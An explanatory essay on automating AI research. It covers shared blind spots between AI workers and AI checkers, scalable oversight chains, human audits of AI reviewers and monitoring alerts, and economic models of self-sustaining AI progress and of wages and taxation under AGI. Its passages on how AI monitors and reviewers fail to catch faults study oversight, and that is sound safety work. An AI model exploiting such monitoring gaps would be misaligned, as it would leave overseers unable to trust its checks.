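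Both studies also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Errors in the answer keys could explain part of this, since good models that give the correct answer would all be marked wrong. But these errors probably don't explain most of the effect, because weaker models also often agree on wrong answers.

The models in those studies are old by now, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found the same pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen answered correctly, but the others could outvote it.

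How far this applies to code or research is uncertain. A code reviewer can run the program instead of relying on what it remembers, and a failed test is evidence whichever model wrote the code. Shared mistakes should matter most where no such test exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research includes many tasks that have no such test, and that people and agents could miss the same systematic errors. A company might then be wrongly confident that its next model is safe, even if no AI system had tried to deceive anyone.

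One remedy is to choose a checker that differs from the worker. Goel and colleagues also found that a strong student model gained more from a weak teacher when the two made less similar mistakes. But a company may have no other model that matches its best one and makes different mistakes, so it may have to use a weaker checker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that supervision succeeds less often as the supervised system becomes more capable relative to its supervisor.

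Engels and colleagues also studied a chain in which each trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. This makes the gap in ability at each step smaller, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of success, the chain succeeds 77% of the time (0.95^5). A checker close to the worker in ability will probably share more of its mistakes, but a weaker checker will miss more on its own, so a company has to balance the two risks.

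### What people still have to do

When AI both produces the work and checks it, people still have to decide what counts as good work. In both of Anthropic's experiments, they did this by choosing the tests. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in safety research to shift from coming up with ideas to designing evaluations. Agents can search for a fix only when a test can detect the failure. Some failures are so new or rare that nobody has written a test for them, and these may matter most in a stronger model.

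People can also check a sample of the approved changes. In the example with 10,000 changes, if the checker never rejects good code, about 1.1% of the changes that the independent checker approves are faulty, compared with about 6.3% for the checker that shares the author's blind spots. Someone who carefully reads 100 approved changes would expect to find about one fault in the first case and six in the second, so a small amount of work can give people warning of a serious problem with the checker.

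Sampling is much less useful for rare disasters. If one approved change in 10,000 contains a catastrophic fault, a person would have to read about 30,000 approved changes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A better approach for such faults is to audit the AI reviewer by giving it cases with known faults and counting how many it finds. Anthropic's test on past incidents was an audit of this kind. Repeating it with faults in Claude's own code would show whether the reviewer does worse on them.

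People's time is also well spent on questions where models disagree. On the Colombian law questions, majority voting discarded the correct answer whenever most models made the same mistake. A person reviewing the disputed questions could have recovered some of those answers, but would have had no reason to check questions on which all the models gave the same wrong answer.

OpenAI's rule for serious alerts gives its staff real authority, because they can stop an agent without proving that something is wrong. If they are still unsure after half an hour, the activity should stop. But they can use this authority only on cases that the automated stages send them. Someone also has to read a sample of the dismissed cases to check whether the system is dismissing real problems.

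All of this depends on people being able to recognise faults. Wen and colleagues say that, for now, they can understand the agents' methods, and that checking a method takes far less time than inventing it would. They expect this to change if developers keep rewarding agents only for results, and propose training agents to produce work that people can follow. In the August study, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results, so that a person could see what it had tried and why. But there were 1,601 methods, so another AI system checked each paper against the code.

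## An economic model of when AI progress would sustain itself

AI already speeds up parts of AI research, but progress could speed up once and then settle down again. Whether it keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the next one. Cunningham and colleagues, mostly at universities, published a model in September 2026 that expresses this as a numerical condition. They conclude that the feedback is probably still too weak to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

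### Why ideas get harder to find

The model builds on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. The AI version tracks algorithmic efficiency (A), which doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally capable AI system with half the computing power. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700.

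In Jones's model, the amount of improvement per year depends on research labour, L, and on how good the algorithms already are:

yearly improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1 − β).

The exponent λ is usually below one because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent 1 − β is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing algorithms. If it is above one, good algorithms make better ones so much easier to find that percentage growth speeds up even with a fixed staff. If it is below one, percentage growth slows unless the staff keeps growing.

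Research on industries from farming to semiconductors puts this elasticity well below one. AI is probably similar, since some of its gains can happen only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. AI has still improved at a steady rate, but companies have had to double or triple their staff and chips every year.

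### Adding AI to the research staff

Cunningham and colleagues then add AI capabilities, C. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and a more capable model helps find better algorithms. If I stands for the flow of new improvements and ε(I, A) for the elasticity of I with respect to A, progress sustains its own acceleration when

ε(I, A) + ε(I, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

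The first term, the direct effect from Jones's model, is how much the flow of new improvements changes when algorithms get 1% better and AI does none of the research. The product is the loop through AI, which is the capability gained from 1% better algorithms multiplied by the research gained from 1% more capability. If either is zero, the loop adds nothing. The threshold is one because the growth rate is I divided by A, so if both double, growth continues at the same rate.

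Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, that 1% better algorithms raise capabilities by 0.8%, and that 1% more capability raises the flow of improvements by 0.5%. The sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. When the algorithms become twice as good, the yearly improvement grows only 1.74 times (2^0.8), so the next doubling takes 15% longer. If the first doubling takes a year, the eleventh takes four, so AI never stops improving, but its percentage growth rate falls toward zero.

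Suppose that AI becomes a better researcher, so that 1% more capability raises the flow of improvements by 1%. The sum is then 0.4 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.2, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. The second doubling takes about ten and a half months. Under the equation, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years in total, though in reality something would run out first. This case differs from the previous one only in how much AI helps, since the number of people and chips is the same.

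### How strong the loop is now

To estimate the real loop, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI and experimental computing power into a single quantity, research effort, and rearrange the condition into three factors:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the model, efficiency and effort both grow about threefold a year, so the return is one. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the model assumes that a proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency raises it as much as the same proportional gain in training compute. Based on past AI models, each unit increase in the natural log of algorithmic efficiency is estimated to add 6.5 ECI points, so doubling efficiency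 adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2).

Doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, which adds 4.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must raise it by about 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15), or closer to 17% with exact compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this threshold if that upgrade had made its research 15% more productive.

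Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the period since February 2025, when Claude Code and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. At that time, no study had conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Taken at face value, that is a productivity gain of roughly 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

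The difference between 9% and 15% grows quickly. Over 15 points, about a year of progress at the recent pace, research productivity would rise

1.09^15 ≈ 3.6 times, compared with 1.15^15 ≈ 8.1 times at the threshold.

A company could therefore more than triple its research productivity in a year and still see its progress slow if it stopped adding people and chips. The three factors in the condition multiply to about 0.56.

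The true figure is probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the gain was 1.55 times, as Redwood Research guessed, each point was worth less than 3%. The survey was also about people's own output, but research needs experiments as well as labour.

### The weakest numbers in the estimate

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on how much research effort a more capable model adds, so they suggest estimating it from budgets. If a company spends its money where it helps most, the share of its research budget that goes to running AI shows how much AI labour contributes. Older studies imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI labour. Even at 30%, running AI would have to take up half the research budget to reach the threshold, and at 15%, all of it.

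No company publishes that share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the share is surely rising. But that part could still be a small fraction of the total if it started near zero.

The return to research is also uncertain. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the figure from the staff survey would exceed. But the recent surge in AI use means that research effort now grows faster than threefold a year. If algorithmic progress hasn't sped up as much, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

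An average over 16 points also doesn't show when the gains came. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If all of the fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points was worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. If we use Redwood Research's guess instead of fourfold, each was worth less than 6%. So it is plausible that the loop is still too weak, but that conclusion depends heavily on how much staff overrate themselves.

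METR later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. That is consistent with a strengthening loop, but it can't show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's inputs kept growing throughout.

### If AI did all the research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought are more inclined to expect a runaway loop. In their 2025 report, they suppose that AI has taken over AI research. Better software then directly adds researchers, because a model that needs half the computing power can run as twice as many copies on the same chips. Whether progress sustains itself then depends mainly on the return to research, which they argue could be high enough to overcome diminishing returns even without more chips.

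Tadepalli lists Forethought's range for the return as 1 to 4. Central estimates from other studies run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of exactly 1, the bottom of Forethought's range. With that value, fully automated research would neither speed up nor slow down. The disagreement between the two papers is smaller than it looks from their conclusions, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate today's loop, in which people still do much of the work.

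Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, models AI progress without assuming full automation. For progress to sustain itself in this model, two things have to improve fast enough at the same time. AI has to take over more research tasks, or the remaining human tasks will hold up everything else, as in Amdahl's law. It also has to need less compute per task, because a fixed number of chips would otherwise be spread over more tasks. The return on each improvement must exceed one. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the spread of automation (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the reduction in compute per task (0.45 to 2.52).

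In simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random, both returns exceeded one 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor to support one. The high figure for automation deserves particular caution because it comes from METR's time horizon and assumes that a model that can do tasks of a certain length can do every research task of that length. But in tests by Kirgis and colleagues, agents managed days of engineering and failed at decisions an expert could have made in minutes.

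### Human judgement

If people still have to make such decisions, the elasticity of new improvements with respect to capability will fall as AI takes over the rest. It could drop below the threshold even if it was above it when the acceleration began.

Automation may advance quickly enough to stay ahead of the tasks that are hard to automate. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), indirect evidence suggests that these tasks need not prevent an explosion in that case. AI could also partly make up for weak judgement by trying many more ideas. This is most plausible for small tests that need little compute. For tests that need a lot of compute, a shortage of chips would limit how many ideas AI could try.

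### The dispute over computing power

Suppose AI provides almost unlimited research labour while the number of chips stays the same. AI researchers could use the chips better by designing experiments more carefully and learning more from small ones. But if good ideas need testing at close to full scale, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips to become available.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated how much companies replace labour with compute when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. A result above one means the two are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a lack of the other. A result below one means they are complements, so the scarcer one limits progress.

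Their first estimate was 2.58, which makes a software-only explosion look possible. When they replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that a company could afford, the estimate fell to −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because computing power got much cheaper but the largest models grew even faster, so each full-scale experiment became more expensive.

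Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right, and they had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also assumed that research always used a third as much compute as training. A later estimate is that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed much over the decade, both results could be wrong.

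In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give compute about two-thirds of the weight among the inputs to research. If the number of chips is fixed, this weighting divides the effective return to research by about three, which brings it below one.

Even if compute does limit research, the limit could be far away. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a Forethought article, calculates that unlimited AI labour on today's chips could speed up software progress about 30 times under one common assumption. If labour and compute have equal weight and σ is the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate, the ceiling is

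maximum speed-up = 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

This gives 32 with σ at 0.83, as in the article, but only 2 with σ at 0.5. A modest change in σ, which nobody has measured well, can therefore make the difference between a dramatic acceleration and a small one. Forethought also quotes Epoch AI's argument that such bottlenecks are common elsewhere in the economy and that AI research is likely to have them too.

Compute per researcher has grown enormously over the past decade, and neither compute nor researchers have become useless without more of the other. This is good evidence that raw computing power and labour aren't strict complements, and so against very low values of σ. It is weaker evidence about full-scale experiments, which have become far more expensive over the same period.

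A company could learn much more by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. OpenAI came close to this with its survey about giving up colleagues or compute to keep coding agents, but it didn't ask how much the research would slow down.

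### Data and training compute

Some apparent progress in algorithms may be progress in data. Filtering the text that models first learn from seems to give a one-time boost, and a shortage of good data could then hold back capabilities however good the algorithms are. Cunningham and colleagues see more room for growth in the data for later stages of training, which AI can help produce. At a workshop in July 2025, an employee of a leading AI company told CSET that he was using AI to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. How much a model learns from these environments depends on their quality, which the anecdote doesn't establish.

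Better algorithms may also need larger training runs. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithmic progress multiplied efficiency by about 2.5 a year for the largest models but by only 1.5 for small ones. They illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which T is training compute:

C = min(A, T) × T.

If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capabilities, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. So an automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips would soon find algorithms it couldn't use.

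However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. If chips were scarce, they and their AI systems would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. This makes a permanent limit less likely, but the search might go slowly at first because such methods have been less explored.

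Even with enough chips, training a large model from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson consider this a real obstacle, but Forethought reports possible ways around it.

### Why experts disagree

Among participants with strong views at CSET's workshop, one group expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, and the other expected progress to level off while AI was still worse than people in some important areas. CSET's January 2026 report describes four ways automation could unfold.

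| Picture | AI progress | People's part in the research |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Speeds up as AI overcomes one bottleneck after another | Falls towards zero |
| Fizzle | Levels off early because each round of gains is too small | Shrinks as automation spreads |
| Amdahl's law | Stays manageable because some tasks resist automation | Remains close |
| Expanding pie | May be very fast | Remains central because research keeps needing new human contributions |

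Researchers could lose most of their work to AI even if the loop stays below the threshold and progress fizzles. In that case, the rest of the world may still avoid very fast change.

CSET doubts that new evidence will settle the dispute, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard in 2025, people who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools. The fast-progress camp also takes the growing list of automated tasks as a sign that the rest will follow. The slow-progress camp replies that AI has so far automated the tasks that are easiest to describe and check.

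The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues makes the disagreement easier to test. If the gain in research effort per ECI point stayed well below 15% through several more generations of models, the case for an explosion would weaken. A rise above 15% would count against an early fizzle, though the rise might not last. The participants broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and that governments and companies should prepare for one now.

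### Better at AI research than at other work

An acceleration inside AI laboratories might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms, such as writing code and running experiments, from the broad capabilities that make AI useful in other paid work. Their condition for accelerating algorithms doesn't include broad capabilities, so AI could get better at AI research ever faster while its usefulness to a hospital or a building firm grew at the old pace.

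Participants in CSET's workshop disagreed about how likely this is. Some thought it obvious that an AI able to automate AI research would succeed at many other things. Others pointed out that AI companies have detailed records of their own research but little data on other industries. Some fields also need slow physical trial and error, which an AI system can't skip by thinking harder. If these obstacles are large, major effects elsewhere will come well after automation in the laboratories, which would give governments time to respond.

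The effects on the economy have been small so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This fits a narrow acceleration, but slow adoption would explain it just as well.

Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration before a broad one, with the fastest gains in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. But they say a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn new tasks from very few examples. The system's advantage could then spread to other work much sooner than earlier experience had suggested.

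### Growth spurts

The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. AI speeds up some parts of model development more than others, and by Amdahl's law the parts it barely speeds up will soon limit the overall pace.

Some methods also have a natural limit. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Other parts of AI development have improved by orders of magnitude, so how long a spurt lasts depends on where the improvements come from.

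METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model and found signs that their gains levelled off early. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but gained little from spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run. METR estimated that improvements made by people cost about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. The agents' results came from a single run, so they show that returns can fall quickly but don't establish where the limit is for newer models.

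Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = share of the gain that survives development × gain in research productivity ÷ rate at which progress gets harder.

If R is above one, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models, and if R is below one, the effect fades. As a research approach nears its limits, progress gets harder and R eventually falls below one, so a spurt ends unless someone finds a new approach. More staff or chips can make progress faster without changing R, so fast progress alone is poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop. R can also rise above one before anyone notices a change in pace.

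The time it takes to develop a new model also limits the speed of a spurt. If R is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next model, the improvement's effect can't double faster than about every ten months, however many researchers work in parallel.

In Burtsev's model, several companies can cross the threshold together even if none does so alone. Suppose a gain at either of two companies produces 0.7 of a further gain at the same company and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Each company has an R of 0.7 by itself, but together they have an R of 1.1. A regulator who measured only one company at a time could therefore miss an acceleration. Burtsev's scenarios also lend some support to Anthropic's argument that publishing details of its research could help others go faster. But the scenarios use illustrative values, so they don't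 show that companies are crossing the threshold together.

### The loop through revenue

Everything so far assumes a fixed number of chips, but better AI also brings in money to buy more of them. Companies use those chips to train more capable models, which earn more money. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop already operates within AI companies. It can raise capabilities even if AI contributes nothing to research. It is slower than the software loop because companies have to find customers, raise money and build data centres before they can use the chips.

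In the full model, the strengths of the loops add up. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, as the staff survey implies, the revenue loop has to supply the other 0.44. Cunningham and colleagues haven't estimated it, but a rough calculation suggests that it could matter. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the frontier has gained about 14 ECI points, or roughly 8% more revenue per point. If spending on training compute rises in step with revenue, the strength of this loop is about

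(ln 3 / 14) × 6.5 ≈ 0.51.

The two loops would then add up to slightly more than one. This total is probably too high, because revenue also grows when more customers start using existing models, and chips get more expensive when every company wants them. With Redwood Research's lower guess for the productivity gain, the total is only about 0.7. Still, the calculation suggests that a forecast based on software alone could leave out about half of the feedback or more.

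Investors, rather than customers, pay for most of what the laboratories spend. Their money can keep the loop going before the revenue arrives, but the loop could stop if they lose confidence. In the longer run, investment in AI can't keep growing faster than the economy that pays for it unless AI makes the economy grow much faster too.

The revenue loop also gives people outside the laboratories more ways to intervene, because it depends on customers who buy the product, investors who fund the next data centre and communities that let a company build it. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A software-only acceleration, by contrast, could take place within one company on chips it already owns.

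## Who earns the income when AI can do the work

Most people pay for AI services out of wages they earn by doing work that AI may one day be able to do. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines what would happen to wages if AI could do all of that work. Restrepo, a Yale economist who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, concludes that people would still earn wages, and that these would be higher on average than before. But he also concludes that the labour share, the part of total income paid for work, would fall towards zero, and nearly all income would go to the owners of the computers.

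### Work that growth depends on

The model assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a supply of compute that grows without limit. Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise him for defining it in economic terms, which makes rigorous discussion possible. The definition leaves room for human jobs, since a task might need so much compute that hiring a person makes more sense.

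Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people, moving goods and doing science, has to increase for the economy to keep growing, unless its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, judicial work and possibly his own profession, academic economics.

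Suppose AI runs the power stations and people make all the deliveries. As compute grows, the economy gets far more power but no more deliveries, so extra power becomes less useful and extra deliveries more valuable. Eventually it becomes worthwhile to use compute for deliveries too. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of bottleneck inside an AI laboratory. In Restrepo's model, AI eventually removes every such bottleneck, because it can do each remaining step with enough compute. People may keep working beside AI in these jobs, but growth no longer depends on their work.

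### Why wages follow the price of compute

Once AI can do a job, an employer can compare a worker with the compute that would replace them:

highest wage = value of one unit of compute × units needed to replace the worker.

If AI would need 20 units of compute to do an hour of someone's work, and each unit could produce $2 worth of goods in another use, hiring the person for an hour frees compute worth $40, so no employer will pay more than that. If AI already does some of the same work, competition between employers keeps the wage from falling below $40. In supplementary work that AI doesn't do, the wage is lower, because at $40 employers would start to automate it.

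So people can earn a wage even if AI is better than they are at everything, because compute used to do their job can't be used for other work. But the formula doesn't guarantee that the wage is enough to live on. Better algorithms need less compute per task. If AI came to need one unit of compute instead of 20 to do an hour of someone's work, the wage would drop to $2 unless each unit had become more valuable. Restrepo assumes that these savings eventually stop.

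Restrepo also argues that AGI can't reduce total wages. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so in an efficient economy they must earn at least that much outside it. The argument holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers also need land, energy and machines, and the AI economy would bid for all of them. Restrepo accepts that it fails in that case, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy too.

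In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat capital as scarce and get a less comforting range of results. In their model, machines take over increasingly complex tasks, and wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. At first, machines make people more productive at the remaining tasks, and wages can rise. If human work has a maximum complexity, wages collapse when automation reaches it. They can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment and leaves too many workers competing for the remaining tasks. If there are always enough harder tasks, wages may rise forever. A few years of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence about later wages.

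Individual workers can lose even when total wages rise. In Restrepo's model, how suddenly they lose depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, AI takes over gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful and only the algorithm is missing, AI takes over all at once. A specialist who earns $200 an hour because few people can do a step that the whole economy needs might earn $40 as soon as the algorithm arrives.

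### How labour's share can fall while wages don't

Suppose 100 people each do one unit of work, compute does another 100 units of exactly the same work, and every unit earns $1. Total income is $200, and labour gets half. If compute then grows to 900 units,

labour share = human work / (human work + compute's work) = 100 / (100 + 900) = 10%.

Each person still earns $1. At 9,900 units of compute, labour's share is 1%, at the same wage.

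How people live in this economy depends on who owns the compute. With 900 units of compute, average income is $10. If all 100 people own equal shares, each gets $1 from work and $9 from ownership. If one person owns all the compute, that person gets $901 and the others still get $1 each.

Restrepo's figures suggest that the labour share wouldn't collapse as soon as someone developed AGI. He puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, and his lowest figure for a human brain is 10^15. Eight billion brains would then have about 8,000 times the capacity of all the computers. Computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since 2007, and at that pace it would take roughly two more decades to match the brains. That date is very uncertain, because the estimates for a brain span a factor of a thousand.

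Wages can also rise while labour's share of income falls. In a second version of the model, AI does science too, and new technology makes both compute and people more productive. Suppose compute already does most of the work and grows by 10% a year, while technology improves by 5%. After twenty years, wages are about 2.7 times as high and output is about 18 times as high, so labour's share is roughly a seventh of what it was.

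### If some work still needs a person

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines a team of superhuman AI therapists that know a patient perfectly and never get tired, and he doubts the patient would insist on a human one, though some patients surely would.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas bases a more hopeful forecast on such preferences. He expects that once people have met their basic needs, they will spend a growing share of their money on things whose value depends on the person who provides them. He calls this part of the economy the relational sector. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that it will hold its value because humans are naturally scarce.

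Suppose that, in the example with 100 people, 30% of total income always goes to services that only a person can provide. With 100 units of compute, 60 people provide these services, the other 40 work beside the machines, and each person and each unit of compute earns $1. With 900 units, demand for human services exceeds what all 100 people can supply, so everyone moves into them and the wage rises. Compute still earns $1 a unit, and its $900 is now 70% of income, which leaves about $386 for labour, or $3.86 each. Labour's share falls from 50% to 30% and stays there, so wages then grow as fast as the income from compute.

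The result depends on that 30% staying constant. If people spend a shrinking share of their growing incomes on human services, labour's share can still fall towards zero, only more slowly. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), point out that this can happen even if machines don't replace every performer or waiter. The machine version only has to be a close enough alternative that spending doesn't shift to the human version as the machine version gets cheaper.

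History supports Imas, since 40% of American workers once worked on farms and other jobs replaced that work. But many of the new jobs existed because machines couldn't do them. The relational sector depends on buyers choosing a person even when a machine can do the job, which seems much more likely for live music than for customer support.

### Who owns the machines

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Patel and Trammell, an economist who also worked on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, think he was wrong about the past. Tools needed workers to use them, so as owners accumulated capital, each unit earned less and wages rose. Capital's share of income in developed countries stayed between 20% and 40%. Once robots can use the tools themselves, they argue, owners can accumulate more capital without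 driving down their returns.

If capital earned all income, income would be about as unequal as ownership. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1%. Housing makes up about half of the poorer half's assets, and automation won't make it much more productive. Many AI companies aren't on the stock market, so small investors can't easily buy shares in them.

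The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think it could settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If saving rates or returns differed, the gap would keep growing. If two fortunes start out equal and one grows by 7% a year while the other grows by 5%, the first will be 6.6 times as large as the second after a century. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment and put their plentiful labour to better use.

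Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise but disputes the inference that it will reach 100%. Investors stop adding machines when the return no longer covers the machines' loss of value plus the return savers want. AI hardware goes out of date quickly. If it loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, new machines have to earn 33% a year, however many already exist. If returns ever fall below that, accumulation stops, and labour might keep 20% or 30% of income permanently.

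This is a serious objection to Restrepo's premise that compute grows without limit. But chips lose value quickly largely because the next generation does more for the same money, so compute can keep growing even if spending on it doesn't. And if machines can do all the work, including building more machines, it isn't clear why returns should fall before land, energy or materials run short. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of global income at about 5%, with few signs that it is rising. Albrecht is more convincing about the transition, which could last for decades, when production still needs both people and machines.

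Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026) doubts that owners could keep most of the gains. A company that produces vast amounts of goods profits only if people buy them, so it has to lower its prices, and workers on the same pay can then buy more. Competition should lower prices wherever several companies offer similar services. Lower prices do much less for someone with neither a wage nor capital.

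The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, objects that both sides take for granted that people, rather than AI systems, will still own the capital, and that human property rights will survive such a change. Most of the proposed remedies depend on the same assumptions.

### What employment data can and can't test

The best-known evidence that AI affects jobs is the Stanford "Canaries" study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. In an August 2026 update, they found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They also state in the title that there is no widespread displacement. The 19% measures employment relative to peers, not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. If employment among their peers had grown by 10%, theirs would have fallen by about 11%. Employers can also open such a gap by hiring fewer beginners, as Anthropic seems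 to have done. Wu, and separately Lambert and Schindler, have reported contrary findings, so the effect remains in dispute.

Neither job losses among young workers nor their absence would test the long-run models, which describe an economy where AI can do all work and compute is abundant. Today AI does some tasks, and companies compete for chips. Losses would fit Restrepo's sudden transition, but also an ordinary technology that changes which skills employers want. If there were no losses, that would fit Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which wages can rise before they collapse.

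The employment studies also measure who has a job, whereas the models describe how income is divided between workers and owners. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share recently reached 44% in American business outside farming, but the share for the whole economy is lower and flatter. A clearer sign would be if pay in automated jobs started to follow the cost of the compute needed to do them.

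### Taxing income that doesn't come from work

Governments rely heavily on taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that such a tax could raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = s / (1 + ε × s).

Here s is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5 and labour's share is 60%, a tax on work could raise up to 46% of output. If the share is 10%, the tax could raise at most 9.5%, and only at a rate of 95%. American taxes now raise about 25% of output in total.

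Economists have proposed several other ways to raise or share the money, and each needs the consent of different people.

| Remedy | Who has to agree | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on consumption | A national parliament | Profits that owners reinvest, spending abroad, unrecorded sales |
| Tax on capital or compute | Most countries that could host the machines | Investment that moves to a low-tax country or never happens |
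| Tax on land and monopoly profits | A national parliament, and other countries where profits can move | Profits that a company presents as a reward for risk |
| Public ownership stakes | A parliament that provides the money, and owners willing to sell or pledge shares | Private companies and new rivals outside the scheme |
| Direct payments | Every later parliament that passes a budget | Nothing by themselves, since the money has to come from one of the other remedies |

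Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption as long as people still do most of it. A constant tax on spending doesn't discourage saving, because it takes the same share whether people spend now or later. It also reaches people who live off capital. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a rate of about 37.5% could replace all current American taxes. Many countries already have a value-added tax to build on. They would also tax AI services bought by consumers but exempt business use. That exemption would tempt people to buy their own AI services through a company. Marginal Revolution suggests heavier taxes on yachts and paintings, and on health care, since most people will still get it near home.

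A consumption tax collects little from owners who spend only a small part of their income. An owner who earns 10% a year on $100 billion and spends $1 billion a year would pay $375 million in tax, less than 4% of the year's income. The rest is taxed if the family spends it later, but until then the fortune keeps growing. Trammell and Patel add that the rich could delay spending until a government lowers the rate. They want a high, progressive tax on capital itself, although they accept that it would slow economic growth.

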